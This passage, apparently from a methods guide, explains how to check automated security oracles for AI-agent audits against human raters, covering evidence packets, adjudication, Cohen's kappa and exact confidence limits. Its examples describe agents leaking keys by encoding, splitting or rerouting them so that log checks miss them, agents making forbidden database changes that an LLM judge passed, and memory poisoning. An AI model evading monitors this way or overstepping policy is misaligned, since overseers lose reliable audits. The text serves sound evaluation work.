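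Comparing a string search with a human rater is nearly worthless. Both can detect whether a key appears in a line of text, so their agreement mostly confirms that they read the line correctly. If the agent sends the key to a different server, the request is missing from the log and both wrongly record "no violation". If the tester forgot to empty the log after the previous episode, both record a violation that didn't happen in the current one.

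Raters with the full episode could notice the agent encoding the key, splitting it or sending it elsewhere. In Im's study, raters identified 11 episodes in which the agent had changed the database when it should have left it alone, such as by cancelling a booking against policy. The study's main language model judge had passed all 11. A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred caught all 11.

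In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) show why the evidence may need to extend beyond the run itself. They had AI agents attack functions that public datasets label vulnerable and record what happened, to check whether the labels were right. Reviewers then examined the source code, inputs, test programs and logs. One dataset entry contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the faulty memory access was in the missing part. The extract ran without error, so the log alone gave no reason to suspect a defect. In another case the crash was real, but it occurred in the calling code before the suspect function received the disputed input.

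Raters need more than the full transcript. A rater who saw only the conversation would miss that some verbal refusals in *LITMUS* came too late to stop the operation. *CoSec* gave its annotators a sensible set of materials: the policy in force, the event being tested, the messages delivered, the agent's responses, the tool trace and the final files.

Full episodes take longer to read, and people miss things in long transcripts. They also leave the cause of a disagreement unclear, since the oracle may have misread its evidence or never received the decisive part. When the oracle is a language model, auditors can tell which happened by rerunning it on the raters' evidence. Im's judge had received shortened records, and 57 of the 120 transcripts exceeded its length limit. With complete transcripts, it still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes, so missing text explained at most one of those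 errors.

For a fixed program, auditors can use the locking step from *RITE*. Raters first label each case from the oracle's own evidence and lock that label, then see the rest of the episode and label the case again. Agreement between the oracle and the first label shows how well the oracle classifies cases from its evidence. A change between the two labels shows where that evidence was inadequate. If there is time for only one rating, rating the full episode is better for most security audits, because an oracle's worst misses tend to involve things missing from its evidence.

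Packets need testing like any other software output. While preparing them, Im found that tool results had been cut short, and rebuilt every packet before labelling began. Truncation had already caused errors elsewhere in the experiment, where a model that had to approve database changes received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode the order's status began at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status. A human with the same truncated record might well have done the same. If the oracle's input and the raters' packets omit the same text, the oracle and the raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

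Auditors also have to decide whether to show raters the expected answer. Im withheld the benchmark's answer key, while *RITE* provided the correct reference evidence. A reference helps raters who don't know the subject, but a mistake in it will probably mislead both the raters and the oracle. Withholding it is safer if the raters know enough to judge without it.

### Choosing raters and settling their disagreements

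Using a single rater takes less work, but when the rater and the oracle disagree, nobody can tell which is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), which tests whether language models warn that a correlation may not be causal, relied on a single rater. A model scored 480 responses on a scale that Okumura had devised. Okumura then rated 50 of them with the automatic scores hidden, and the two sets of scores matched for 90% of the responses. All 50 came from one model in one condition, so Okumura knew both while rating. Okumura acknowledges that the check doesn't cover the other models and conditions. It also doesn't show whether a second person would apply the scale in the same way.

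Auditors can usually get two raters for a few dozen cases, with a third person available to settle disagreements. If three people rate every case, the auditors can take a majority vote. Voting is quick and prevents one forceful person from dominating a discussion, but two careless raters can outvote a careful one. Discussion suits technical cases better because it makes raters point to evidence. Either way, the auditors should keep the labels raters gave before any discussion, because agreement calculated after they confer means little.

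Im's two raters disagreed at least once on 62 of the 120 episodes. They settled the disagreements in a meeting and recorded a reason for each decision. Im then repeated the analysis using only the labels the raters had agreed on independently. The main findings held for task handling and database changes. The ranking of the automatic methods changed for policy compliance, so Im makes no claim about which was best there. Any audit with many adjudicated labels should run this check.

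Authors often rate their own systems' output. They know the rules and can read the evidence, which is important in security work, but they also hope for a particular result and may recognise particular episodes even with the names removed. In *VulValidate*, the two reviewers belonged to Zhang and Chen's own team and used criteria they had helped to write. The agents' decisions stayed hidden during the individual reviews and the discussion that settled differences, which is stricter than hiding them only at the start.

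Blinding of this kind does not stop reviewers from sharing the oracle's definition of a vulnerability. For one of the datasets, these reviewers supported 92% of the sampled decisions that a function was vulnerable and 99% of the decisions that a label was wrong. In two earlier studies, other people had labelled some of the same dataset by hand. The agents matched one of those studies on 71 of 92 functions, or 77%. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agents had confirmed a vulnerability and the earlier raters had called the function secure. The earlier raters traced the officially reported flaw to another function in seven of those cases, and in the other ten they judged that the code change behind the "vulnerable" label was not a security fix. Zhang and Chen's agents could confirm any real defect in the function, whether or not it was the reported flaw. When authors act as raters, they can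 show that an oracle applies their rule, but outsiders may not accept the rule.

At least one rater should therefore come from outside the project. Im's second rater was a product manager who had not helped design the study. That was better than using two authors, though Im points out that both raters worked for the same company. *Who Pays the Price?* used both authors and student volunteers as raters.

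Outside raters must also be able to judge the runs correctly. *RITE* recruited six people through a campus forum for a task advertised as taking about 50 minutes, and each rated 50 runs. At that pace, they would have had about a minute per run to read a complete agent trajectory, give two blind answers and review the judge's reasoning. They may have accepted plausible answers because they were rushed, which would fit the direction of the 22 disagreements. In a security audit, a rater who can't recognise encoded credentials will miss the same leaks that a simple oracle misses. Auditors can test for this by mixing a few runs with known answers into the packets and checking how each rater labels them.

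### When a rater cannot tell

Some episodes don't contain enough evidence for any label. If the form offers only "violation" and "no violation", raters have to guess, and their guesses look like real judgements. Ma and colleagues had their traces labelled with the oracle's own four verdicts, none of which means "cannot tell". This may not have mattered for *ASEval*, but in a pilot for *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an automatic detector could not reach a conclusion on 12 of one model's 17 fault events.

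A "cannot tell" option creates a counting problem, because auditors can raise the agreement rate by dropping the unclear cases. Disagreements between raters cause the same problem if nobody adjudicates them. *Hippo* (2026), a study of web agents, left out five runs on which its two annotators disagreed and one that was inconclusive. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of agents that operate computers, left out six disagreements. Zhang and Chen's reviewers reached a verdict of supported, contradicted or insufficient evidence on each of 581 decisions, and the published rates keep all 581 in the denominator. The choice changes the results as follows:

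| Comparison | Unclear or disputed | Agreement without those cases | Agreement if all count against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hippo* | 6 of 200 | 183 of 194 (94.3%) | 183 of 200 (91.5%) |
| *LPS-Bench* | 6 of 216 | 202 of 210 (96.2%) | 202 of 216 (93.5%) |
| Zhang and Chen, all decisions | 24 of 581 | 545 of 557 (97.8%) | 545 of 581 (93.8%) |
| Zhang and Chen, "vulnerable" decisions in the DiverseVul dataset | 10 of 100 | 90 of 90 (100%) | 90 of 100 (90.0%) |

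The last row is the most worrying because dropping ten cases would have turned a 90% result into a perfect one, even though the reviewers had found that one decision in ten lacked essential support. Counting every unclear case against the oracle can be too harsh, since some of its verdicts may be right. But when an audit claims that evidence backs each reported violation, a verdict that the evidence can't support contradicts that claim. The fairest approach is to publish the number of unclear cases and the agreement rate with and without them.

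Raters should also give a reason whenever they choose "cannot tell". If a log is missing, the auditors may be able to recover it and issue a new packet. If the evidence is complete but the security rule doesn't settle the case, the rule needs changing, and the raters have to relabel every case under the new version.

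## Computing agreement from the table of counts

Once the raters have locked their labels, auditors can count the cases in a two-by-two table like the one for *ASEval*. Raw agreement is easy to read from the table, but it can be high by chance. If two people each label a random 95% of episodes "no violation", they will match on about 90% of all episodes. Cohen's kappa corrects for these chance matches.

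Cohen proposed kappa in 1960. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) describes it as an extension of a coefficient that Scott published in 1955. Scott assumed that the two raters use any given label equally often, while Cohen allowed their frequencies to differ.

### Kappa step by step

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAntibody*, built 200 test cases for a defence against prompt injection. Two inspectors who had written none of the cases then judged separately whether each was fit to use. There was no oracle, so the table compares one person with another:

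| | Inspector B: qualified | Inspector B: unqualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A: qualified | 190 | 3 | 193 |
| Inspector A: unqualified | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 191 | 9 | 200 |

The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

1. Observed agreement is (190 + 6) / 200, or 0.980.
2. For chance agreement, suppose the two inspectors' judgements were unrelated. Inspector A accepted 96.5% of cases and inspector B accepted 95.5%, so both would accept 0.965 × 0.955, or 92.2%. Both would reject 0.035 × 0.045, or 0.2%. Together that makes 0.923.
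3. The inspectors beat chance by 0.980 − 0.923, or 0.057. The most they could have beaten it by is 1 − 0.923, or 0.077.
4. Kappa is 0.057 / 0.077, or 0.74.

Chance alone would produce about 185 matches, which leaves about 15 that the inspectors could gain by judgement, and they gained about 11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The method is the same with more than two labels, with each label adding its own term to the observed and the chance agreement.

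Weng and colleagues sent back every case that either inspector had rejected, ten in all, for redesign and another inspection, rather than using kappa to decide which cases to keep. This is a good habit for auditors too, because a disagreement often points to a specific fault in a case or a rule.

### How the mix of cases changes kappa

The two inspectors disagreed on only four of 200 cases, but their kappa was 0.74. In *ASEval*, the oracle and the human disagreed on seven of 200, and kappa was 0.91. The inspectors' kappa was lower because their chance agreement was higher. They rejected so few cases that chance agreement was 92%, compared with 62% in *ASEval*, where about a quarter of the sample were violations. Because less agreement beyond chance was possible for the inspectors, each of their disagreements lowered kappa by about 0.065, compared with 0.013 in *ASEval*.

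*ATOBench* shows the same effect within one study. Two copies of a language model read 450 reports written by agents that look for security holes, and judged whether each report mentioned a particular vulnerability and whether it claimed to have confirmed it. The copies agreed on 96.0% of reports for both questions, but kappa was 0.747 for the first and 0.905 for the second. These figures imply chance agreement of about 84% and 58%. If both copies gave the rarer answer at the same rate, that rate was roughly 9% on the first question and 30% on the second. Neither kappa accounts for errors that the two copies share, and copies of one model probably share many.

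The effect can be large for an oracle. The next table takes the sensitivity (96.0%) and specificity (96.7%) of the *ASEval* oracle and calculates what would happen at other prevalences, assuming that the reference labels are correct:

| Prevalence of violations | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.3% | 50.0% | 0.93 | 97% |
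| 25% | 96.5% | 61.8% | 0.91 | 91% |
| 10% | 96.6% | 79.9% | 0.83 | 76% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 87.8% | 0.72 | 60% |
| 2% | 96.7% | 93.0% | 0.52 | 37% |
| 1% | 96.7% | 94.8% | 0.35 | 23% |

The oracle is equally accurate in every row, and raw agreement rises slightly, but kappa falls from 0.93 to 0.35. Auditors who balance their validation cases, as they usually should, will therefore get a higher kappa than they would get for the same oracle across the whole audit. They should report the sample's prevalence next to the kappa and avoid comparing kappas between studies with different prevalence. Banerjee and colleagues give the same warning about medical studies, where the same raters can get different kappas in two populations.

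Rare labels also make kappa unstable. In *MutMem*, Saidi (2026) planted false passages in a memory system for agents, then checked 200 answers for the false claims that the attacker wanted. Saidi had built the system, so was not an independent rater, but rated the answers without seeing the language model judge's verdicts. Saidi and the judge both found the false claim in four answers, each found it in one answer where the other did not, and neither found it in 194. Raw agreement was 99.0% and kappa was 0.795, with a 95% interval from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

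The interval comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the study's questions with replacement and recalculates kappa each time. Some samples leave out both disagreements, which makes kappa 1. Others leave out every answer in which both raters found the claim, and kappa falls to 0 or slightly below. Changing a single label in the original table also has a large effect. If the judge had missed one of the four shared findings, kappa would have been 0.66, and if both raters had agreed that one of the disputed answers was clean, it would have been 0.89.

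Saidi and the same judge also labelled whether each of the 200 answers was correct. They disagreed more often, on seven answers, but kappa was higher at 0.911, with a narrow interval of 0.82 to 0.98, because both labels were common. The precision of kappa therefore depends heavily on how many cases have the rarer label, but it also depends on the total number of cases. *Statistical Inference for G-indices of Agreement* (Bonett, 2022) cites simulations in which the usual formula for kappa's interval needed at least 100 cases and the bootstrap at least 35. If the raters never disagree, the bootstrap is useless at any sample size, because no draw can contain a disagreement.

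### When kappa is zero or undefined

If both raters use the same single label for every case, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so the formula for kappa becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. This happened in *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), a study of how data-analysis agents cope when a tool returns a plausible but wrong result. Two annotators labelled 200 runs, and both answered "no" every time when asked whether a run was too ambiguous to judge. Tao and Yin correctly report kappa for that question as undefined instead of 1.0, because the labels give no evidence that the annotators would recognise an ambiguous run or agree on which runs were ambiguous.

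If only one of the raters gives every case the same label, kappa is 0 regardless of the raw agreement. Bonett gives an example with 100 cases in which one rater put all of them in the first category and the other put 80 there. They agreed on 80% of the cases, but the agreement expected by chance was also 80% (1 × 0.80), so kappa was 0.

Suppose an auditor draws 200 episodes at random from an audit with few violations, and the oracle clears them all. If the human rater also clears them all, kappa is undefined. If the human rater finds one violation, raw agreement is 99.5% and kappa is 0. The auditor can learn little about the oracle from either result. Until the auditor adds violations to the sample, they should report the counts and, in the first case, write "undefined" for kappa.

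### The dispute over rare labels

Critics have long objected that kappa can be low when two raters rarely disagree. Bonett traces this "paradox" to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti and illustrates it with 100 cases. The raters agree that 97 cases belong in one category and one belongs in the other, and they disagree on the remaining two. Raw agreement is 98%, the same as for the two inspectors, but kappa is only 0.49.

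Kappa can also rise when two raters use the labels at different rates, even if they agree no more often. In another of Bonett's examples, two raters agree on 70 of 100 cases and each uses the first label 50 times, which gives a kappa of 0.40. If they still agree on 70, but one uses that label 35 times and the other 65, kappa rises to 0.45. An oracle that flags far too many episodes could therefore get a higher kappa than one with the same number of errors split evenly between false flags and misses.

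Bonett's deeper objection is that kappa calculates chance agreement as if a rater who was guessing would use each label as often as they did when judging. An inspector who accepts 96.5% of cases after reading them carefully has no particular reason to accept 96.5% when guessing.

The reply is that rare classes are harder to label reliably, so kappa should fall. Bonett accepts this for reliability in the statistical sense, which is how well the labels tell cases apart, but rejects it for agreement, which is how often the raters match. When nearly every case is the same, a few mistakes can outweigh the real differences between cases. Both positions are reasonable, but an auditor is usually more concerned with reliability, because the oracle has to pick out a few violations from many clean episodes. In the table above, the share of flags that are correct falls from 97% to 23% as kappa falls,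 and raw agreement does not reflect this drop.

### Alternatives to kappa

Several other measures use the same four counts. Let *a* be the number of cases where both raters choose the rarer label, *b* the number where only the first rater does, *c* the number where only the second does, *d* the number where neither does, and *n* the total.

- **Gwet's AC1** keeps kappa's formula but sets chance agreement to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of the two raters' rates for the rarer label, or (2*a* + *b* + *c*) / 2*n*.
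- **Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa** sets chance agreement to one half, as if guessing raters tossed a coin. It simplifies to 2 × observed agreement − 1. With two labels it equals the G-index, which Bonett recommends.
- **Positive specific agreement** is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*). It measures agreement on the rarer label and ignores the cases that neither rater gave it.
- **Negative specific agreement** is 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*), the same measure for the common label.

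The table below applies them to the two inspectors, with "unqualified" as the rarer label. The last column is an invented comparison in which an oracle clears all 200 episodes and a human finds violations in four. Both columns have four disagreements.

| Measure | The two inspectors (*a* = 6, *b* = 1, *c* = 3, *d* = 190) | An oracle that never flags (*a* = 0, *b* = 0, *c* = 4, *d* = 196) |
|---|---|---|
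| Raw agreement | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.740 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Positive specific agreement | 0.750 | 0 |
| Negative specific agreement | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The useless oracle scores slightly higher on AC1 than the two careful inspectors do. AC1's estimate of chance agreement shrinks as a label becomes rare, while kappa's grows. For the inspectors, chance agreement is about 8% under AC1 and 92% under kappa. The adjusted kappa is the same for both columns, because with two labels it is only raw agreement on a different scale.

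Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, recommend the opposite. They generated all 1,028,789 possible two-by-two tables with up to 68 cases and compared ten coefficients on them. They ranked the G-index first and AC1 a close second, and found kappa unreliable on lopsided tables, which they say are normal in research. Their recommendation is fair for summarising how often two raters match, but it would be dangerous in a security audit because an oracle that never finds anything could be reported with a coefficient of 0.98.

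They also rank positive specific agreement (under the name F1) near the bottom, because it ignores agreement on the common label. Reporting negative specific agreement beside it solves that problem. Saidi reports both, with 0.80 for answers containing the false claim and 0.995 for the rest, which is much easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.795. But the 0.80 rests on only six answers, a limitation that a different coefficient wouldn't remove.

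### Comparing an oracle with a reference

Swapping the two raters leaves kappa unchanged. This suits two people rating with the same instructions, because neither is the standard for the other. But when auditors check an oracle against human labels they have chosen to treat as correct, the direction of each error matters.

In *ASEval*, the oracle raised five false alarms and missed two violations. If the human's and the oracle's labels were swapped, the oracle would have raised two false alarms and missed five violations. Kappa would still be 0.91, but sensitivity would drop from 96.0% to 90.6% and specificity would rise from 96.7% to 98.6%. An auditor looking for data leaks would much prefer the original oracle. Kappa also doesn't show that in all seven of Saidi's disagreements with the judge about correctness, Saidi accepted the answer and the judge rejected it. Banerjee and colleagues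 advise starting any assessment by comparing how often each rater uses each label, which would have revealed this pattern (Saidi accepted 150 answers and the judge accepted 143).

In the study by Tao and Yin, people agreed with each other much better than the oracle agreed with them. The two annotators gave identical answers to every question on all 200 runs, so kappa between them was 1.0 wherever it was defined. Tao and Yin then compared the annotators' labels with those of their automatic scorer, which they had frozen beforehand. The behaviours in the last four rows apply only to the 77 runs in which the agent had received a corrupted result. The kappas follow from the published counts:

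| Label | Runs the annotators marked | Of those, the scorer marked | Raw agreement | Kappa, scorer and annotators | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 184 of 200 | 176 | 96.0% | 0.78 | 95.7% |
| Checked the evidence | 64 of 77 | 61 | 96.1% | 0.87 | 95.3% |
| Recovered after noticing or checking | 60 of 77 | 52 | 89.6% | 0.74 | 86.7% |
| Adopted the wrong answer | 14 of 77 | 12 | 97.4% | 0.91 | 85.7% |
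| Noticed something was wrong | 1 of 77 | 0 | 98.7% | 0 | 0% |

The scorer never marked a behaviour that the annotators had not marked, so all its errors were misses. The highest kappa in the table, 0.91, is for a label on which the scorer missed one case in seven. Raw agreement was highest on the last label, where the scorer marked no cases.

That last row rests on a single run, but an earlier batch of 120 runs provides better evidence. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether the agent in those runs had noticed a problem, with a kappa of 0.83 before they settled their differences. But the scorer found only 3% of the runs they finally marked as ones where it had, even though Tao and Yin had used this batch to develop the scorer.

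Human agreement on the same question was much weaker in another batch of 240 runs. Two annotators matched on 85.8% of them, but kappa was only 0.09, barely above chance. When agreement is this weak, auditors should rewrite the question before they calculate an oracle's sensitivity. Two questions can also have nearly the same kappa but very different numbers of disagreements. In the same batch, the annotators disagreed 27 times about whether the final answer was correct and three times about whether the agent had adopted the wrong answer, and the kappas were 0.718 and 0.721.

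### Where "almost perfect" comes from

Papers often translate kappa into words. The best-known scale is by Landis and Koch, who published it in 1977. Banerjee and colleagues note that these bands were admitted to be "clearly arbitrary" when they were first suggested, but later authors adopted them as standards anyway. Silveira and Siqueira set them beside two rival scales:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
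|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 0 to 0.2 | Slight | Poor | Poor |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | Substantial | Good | Excellent |
| 0.8 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

Saidi's kappa of 0.795 is "substantial", "good" or "excellent", depending on the scale, but its interval covers every band from "slight" upwards. The scales also don't account for prevalence. In the prevalence table, the oracle's accuracy stays the same, but its kappa on the Landis and Koch scale is "almost perfect" when 10% of episodes are violations, "moderate" at 2% and "fair" at 1%.

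Silveira and Siqueira point out that Cohen recommended dividing kappa by the highest value the raters' totals allow before judging its strength, a step that most researchers seem to have forgotten. The two inspectors rejected seven and nine cases, so they could have agreed on at most 198 of the 200, which would give a kappa of 0.87. Dividing their actual kappa of 0.74 by this maximum gives 0.85, which changes the label from "substantial" to "almost perfect".

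None of these scales accounts for the consequences of an error. Two missed violations in 50 might be acceptable in a comparison of research prototypes but unacceptable for an agent that handles medical records. Auditors can set a more useful threshold by deciding, before they see the labels, how many misses and how many false alarms they can tolerate. If a journal or client requires a verbal band, auditors should name the scale and print the four counts beside the band.

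## What a kappa of 1.0 on a few dozen cases shows

Suppose auditors check an oracle on 36 episodes. People label 18 of them violations and 18 non-violations, and the oracle agrees with them on every episode, so kappa is 1.0. We assume for now that the cases are independent, so an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely. The true disagreement rate is the rate the auditors would find if people labelled every episode of this kind. It could be zero, but a faulty oracle can also match the human labels on all 36 episodes.

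### Why the usual error bars vanish

The textbook standard error of a proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of cases that match and *n* is the number of cases. If every case matches, *p* is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a real benchmark of 20 questions. The formula also understates uncertainty in less extreme cases. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

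Kappa has its own standard error, which Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969. Wonders of Biostatistics' *Agreement and the kappa statistic* (2012) writes it as:

standard error = √((A + B − C) / *n*) / (1 − chance agreement)

A sums the table cells where the raters agree, B sums the cells where they disagree, and C is a correction. When kappa is 1, A is the share of cases that match, which is 1. B is 0 because the disagreement cells are empty, and C is 1. The standard error is therefore zero again, whatever the number of cases.

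A sensible proposal for the verbal scales also fails at a kappa of 1.0, because the estimated standard error is zero. Gwet (2018) argues in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design* that a label such as "substantial" should depend on the standard error. A coefficient of 0.67 earns that label if its standard error is 0.04 but only "moderate" if it is 0.15. The same method would call a kappa of 1.0 "almost perfect" with complete certainty, even if it came from four cases.

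The bootstrap doesn't help either. Like the standard errors, it estimates uncertainty from variation within the sample, but all 36 cases match, so every resample gives a kappa of 1.0. (About three resamples in 100 billion would contain only one class and leave kappa undefined.)

### An exact limit

Auditors can instead ask which true agreement rates would make 36 straight matches believable. If the oracle and the human agree on a share *p* of all such episodes, the chance that *n* independent cases all match is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the value of *p* for which *p*^*n* equals 0.025:

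lower limit = 0.025^(1/*n*)

When the oracle and the human ratings agree on all 36 cases, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from 90.3% to 100%, so the true disagreement rate could be as high as 9.7%. This interval is called exact, or Clopper-Pearson, because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve.

The limits for sensitivity and specificity are lower because each is based on only 18 cases. For 18 matches out of 18, the formula gives 81.5%. The oracle could be missing almost one violation in five, and the auditors should say so if they are mainly worried about missed leaks.

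The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the disagreement rate *d* without a calculator. An auditor who needs only that limit can put the whole 5% at one end and solve (1 − *d*)^*n* = 0.05 for *n* cases. For small *d*, the left side is close to e^(−*nd*), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so *d* is about 3/*n*. For 36 cases, the rule gives 8.3%, while the exact one-sided figure is 8.0%. For a two-sided interval, 3.7 replaces the 3.

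Authors should state whether they use 3/n or 3.7/n. Kwon reports a 95% lower bound of 75% for the model that rejected all 12 altered claims, which matches 1 − 3/12. For 178 claims with no errors, Kwon gives a "rule-of-three" figure of 2.1%, which fits 3.7/178 rather than 3/178.

The table shows what a perfect result can support at other sample sizes:

| Cases, all matching | Lower limit for agreement (two-sided 95%) | Lower limit for each class, if the classes are equal | Highest disagreement rate (one-sided 95%) | Rule of three |
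|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.2% | 69.2% | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 36 | 90.3% | 81.5% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| 60 | 94.0% | 88.4% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval unnecessarily wide and prefer the Wilson interval, which approximates the binomial but remains reliable on small samples. For a perfect score, the two hardly differ. Wilson's lower limit is 90.4% for 36 cases and 82.4% for 18. The exact interval seems the better choice for a security audit because it is guaranteed to cover the true rate at least 95% of the time if the cases are independent.

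Small samples also can't reliably distinguish perfect agreement from nearly perfect agreement. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which tests automatically generated scoring rubrics, one author rated 40 answers without seeing the oracle's labels. The oracle raised one false alarm and missed one violation, for a kappa of 0.89. The exact interval for 38 matches out of 40 is 83.1% to 99.4%, and for 40 out of 40 it would have been 91.2% to 100%. These intervals overlap substantially, so the results don't show that an oracle with a kappa of 1.0 on 40 cases is better than this one. The oracle caught 13 of the 14 violations, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 66% to almost 100%.

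All 13 of the predefined honest answers in *ImpossibleRubrics* matched, but the paper warns that this is not the oracle's specificity, because the false alarm fell on another answer that the rater considered honest. The specificity is 25 out of 26. An auditor can nearly always find a subgroup with no errors in a small table, and a limit calculated for a subgroup chosen because it has no errors is misleading.

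An exact limit applies only to the episodes from which the auditors drew their sample. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients and Statistical Inference* stresses that auditors must define this population and select from it at random. If the auditors wrote ten of the 36 cases themselves as controls, the 36 are not a random sample of any population, and the 90.3% limit has no clear meaning.

However, the usual formula is too pessimistic if the population is small. Suppose an audit has 60 episodes in total and the auditors check a random 36. If the oracle had mislabelled four of the 60, there would be a 2.2% chance that the sample contained none of those four, so at most three wrong labels (5% of the episodes) remain plausible. Checking every case eliminates sampling error, as Han did by having annotators label all 216 decision states that the oracle reached.

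### The same limit as a kappa

Auditors who report kappa will want its lower limit too. They can get a rough one by putting the limit for agreement into the usual formula. With 18 violations and 18 non-violations, chance agreement is 0.5:

(0.903 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81

Now suppose the 36 cases had included only four violations. Chance agreement would be (4/36)² + (32/36)², or 0.802:

(0.903 − 0.802) / (1 − 0.802) = 0.51

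Both samples have 36 matches and a kappa of 1.0, but the second is compatible with a true kappa of about 0.51, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

The translation assumes that violations are as common in the population as in the sample. It also assumes that the oracle flags as many episodes as the human does, which means that its misses and false alarms are equal in number. This second assumption doesn't matter if the human labels half the cases violations, because chance agreement is then one half no matter how often the oracle flags.

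In the lopsided sample it matters a lot. Roldán-Nofuentes and Sidaty-Regad (2024), in *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio*, give a formula for a family of weighted kappas, which for Cohen's kappa becomes:

kappa = 2*pq*(sensitivity + specificity − 1) / (*p*(1 − *Q*) + *qQ*)

Here *p* is the prevalence, *q* is 1 − *p*, and *Q* is the share of cases that the oracle flags. Kappa would be 0.64 if the 9.7% disagreement consisted entirely of false alarms, and 0.20 if it consisted entirely of misses. The 0.20 is too pessimistic, because the oracle would have to miss 88% of violations and would then have only a 0.02% chance of catching all four in the sample. The 0.51 is therefore a reasonable translation of the 9.7% into kappa, but it isn't an exact confidence limit.

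Wonders of Biostatistics describes an interval by Donner and Eliasziw that contains every value of kappa that a chi-squared test would not reject given the observed counts. This interval does not shrink to a single point when the observed kappa is 1. Its lower limit is also 0.81 for the balanced sample, and 0.59 for the one with four violations. The chi-squared approximation is poor with so few violations, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.59 means little.

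Putting the class limit of 81.5% into the formula for both sensitivity and specificity would be a mistake. It would give a kappa of 0.63, but an oracle this inaccurate in both classes would match the human ratings on all 36 cases only 0.06% of the time.

The simplest way to avoid these complications is to report the exact interval for agreement beside kappa, as *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* does for its automatic detectors. When the sample has four violations, auditors should also report the lower limit for sensitivity, which is only 40%. That limit makes it clearer than any kappa does that the sample can't show whether the oracle catches most violations.

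### How often a flawed oracle would pass

The same arithmetic gives the chance that an oracle with a known error rate gets through all 36 cases:

| True disagreement rate | True kappa with balanced classes | Chance of 36 matches out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 70% |
| 2% | 0.96 | 48% |
| 3.5% | 0.93 | 28% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.03% |

The 3.5% row uses the disagreement rate from *ASEval*, where Ma and colleagues found seven disagreements in 200 traces. If they had labelled only 36 traces, they would have had a better than one-in-four chance of finding no disagreements and reporting a perfect oracle. With 200 traces, that chance was less than one in a thousand.

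An oracle that disagrees with the human raters on 5% of cases would mislabel about 500 episodes in an audit of 10,000, but it would still pass about one check in six. An oracle that never raises a false alarm but misses one violation in ten has almost the same chance of passing, 15%, because its errors can appear only among the 18 violations.

Repeating the check makes perfect agreement by chance much more likely. If auditors test an oracle with a 5% disagreement rate on four separate samples of 36 cases, the chance that at least one sample shows perfect agreement is about 50%. Auditors should therefore report every check they ran, including any they considered a rehearsal.

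### What a Bayesian analysis adds

The 16% in the table is the chance that an oracle with a 5% disagreement rate passes. Readers can easily mistake it for the chance that an oracle that has passed has a disagreement rate that high. To calculate the second probability, auditors need a Bayesian prior, which is their estimate of how likely each disagreement rate was before the check.

Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every agreement rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* matches out of *n*, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.025^(1/(*n* + 1)). For 36 cases that is 90.5%, compared with 90.3% for the exact interval, so the uniform prior raises the lower end by as much as one more matching case would. With this prior, the auditors can say that the true agreement rate is above 90.5% with a probability of 97.5%, which is the kind of statement people usually want.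 The probability that the rate is above 95% rises from 5% before the 36 matches to 85% after them.

Those probabilities are only as reliable as the prior. A uniform prior assumes that a carefully built oracle is as likely to agree with people 10% of the time as 95% of the time, which hardly anyone believes. It is popular because it contributes little, so the result depends mostly on the data.

A more confident prior can account for nearly all of the lower limit. Suppose auditors trust their oracle as much as if they had already seen it match the human ratings on 98 cases. Their lower limit is 96.3% before they label anything and 97.3% after the 36 real cases. That is well above 90.5%, but the check raised it by only one percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues note that informative priors are controversial and that auditors usually lack the knowledge to justify them. Auditors who use one should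 also publish the limit from the prior alone.

### How many cases to plan for

Auditors can turn the one-sided formula around to find how many cases they need. To show that disagreement is below a chosen rate *d*, they need at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*) cases with no disagreement. That is 59 cases for 5% and 299 for 1%. The last column gives the number they need if they want to allow for one disagreement:

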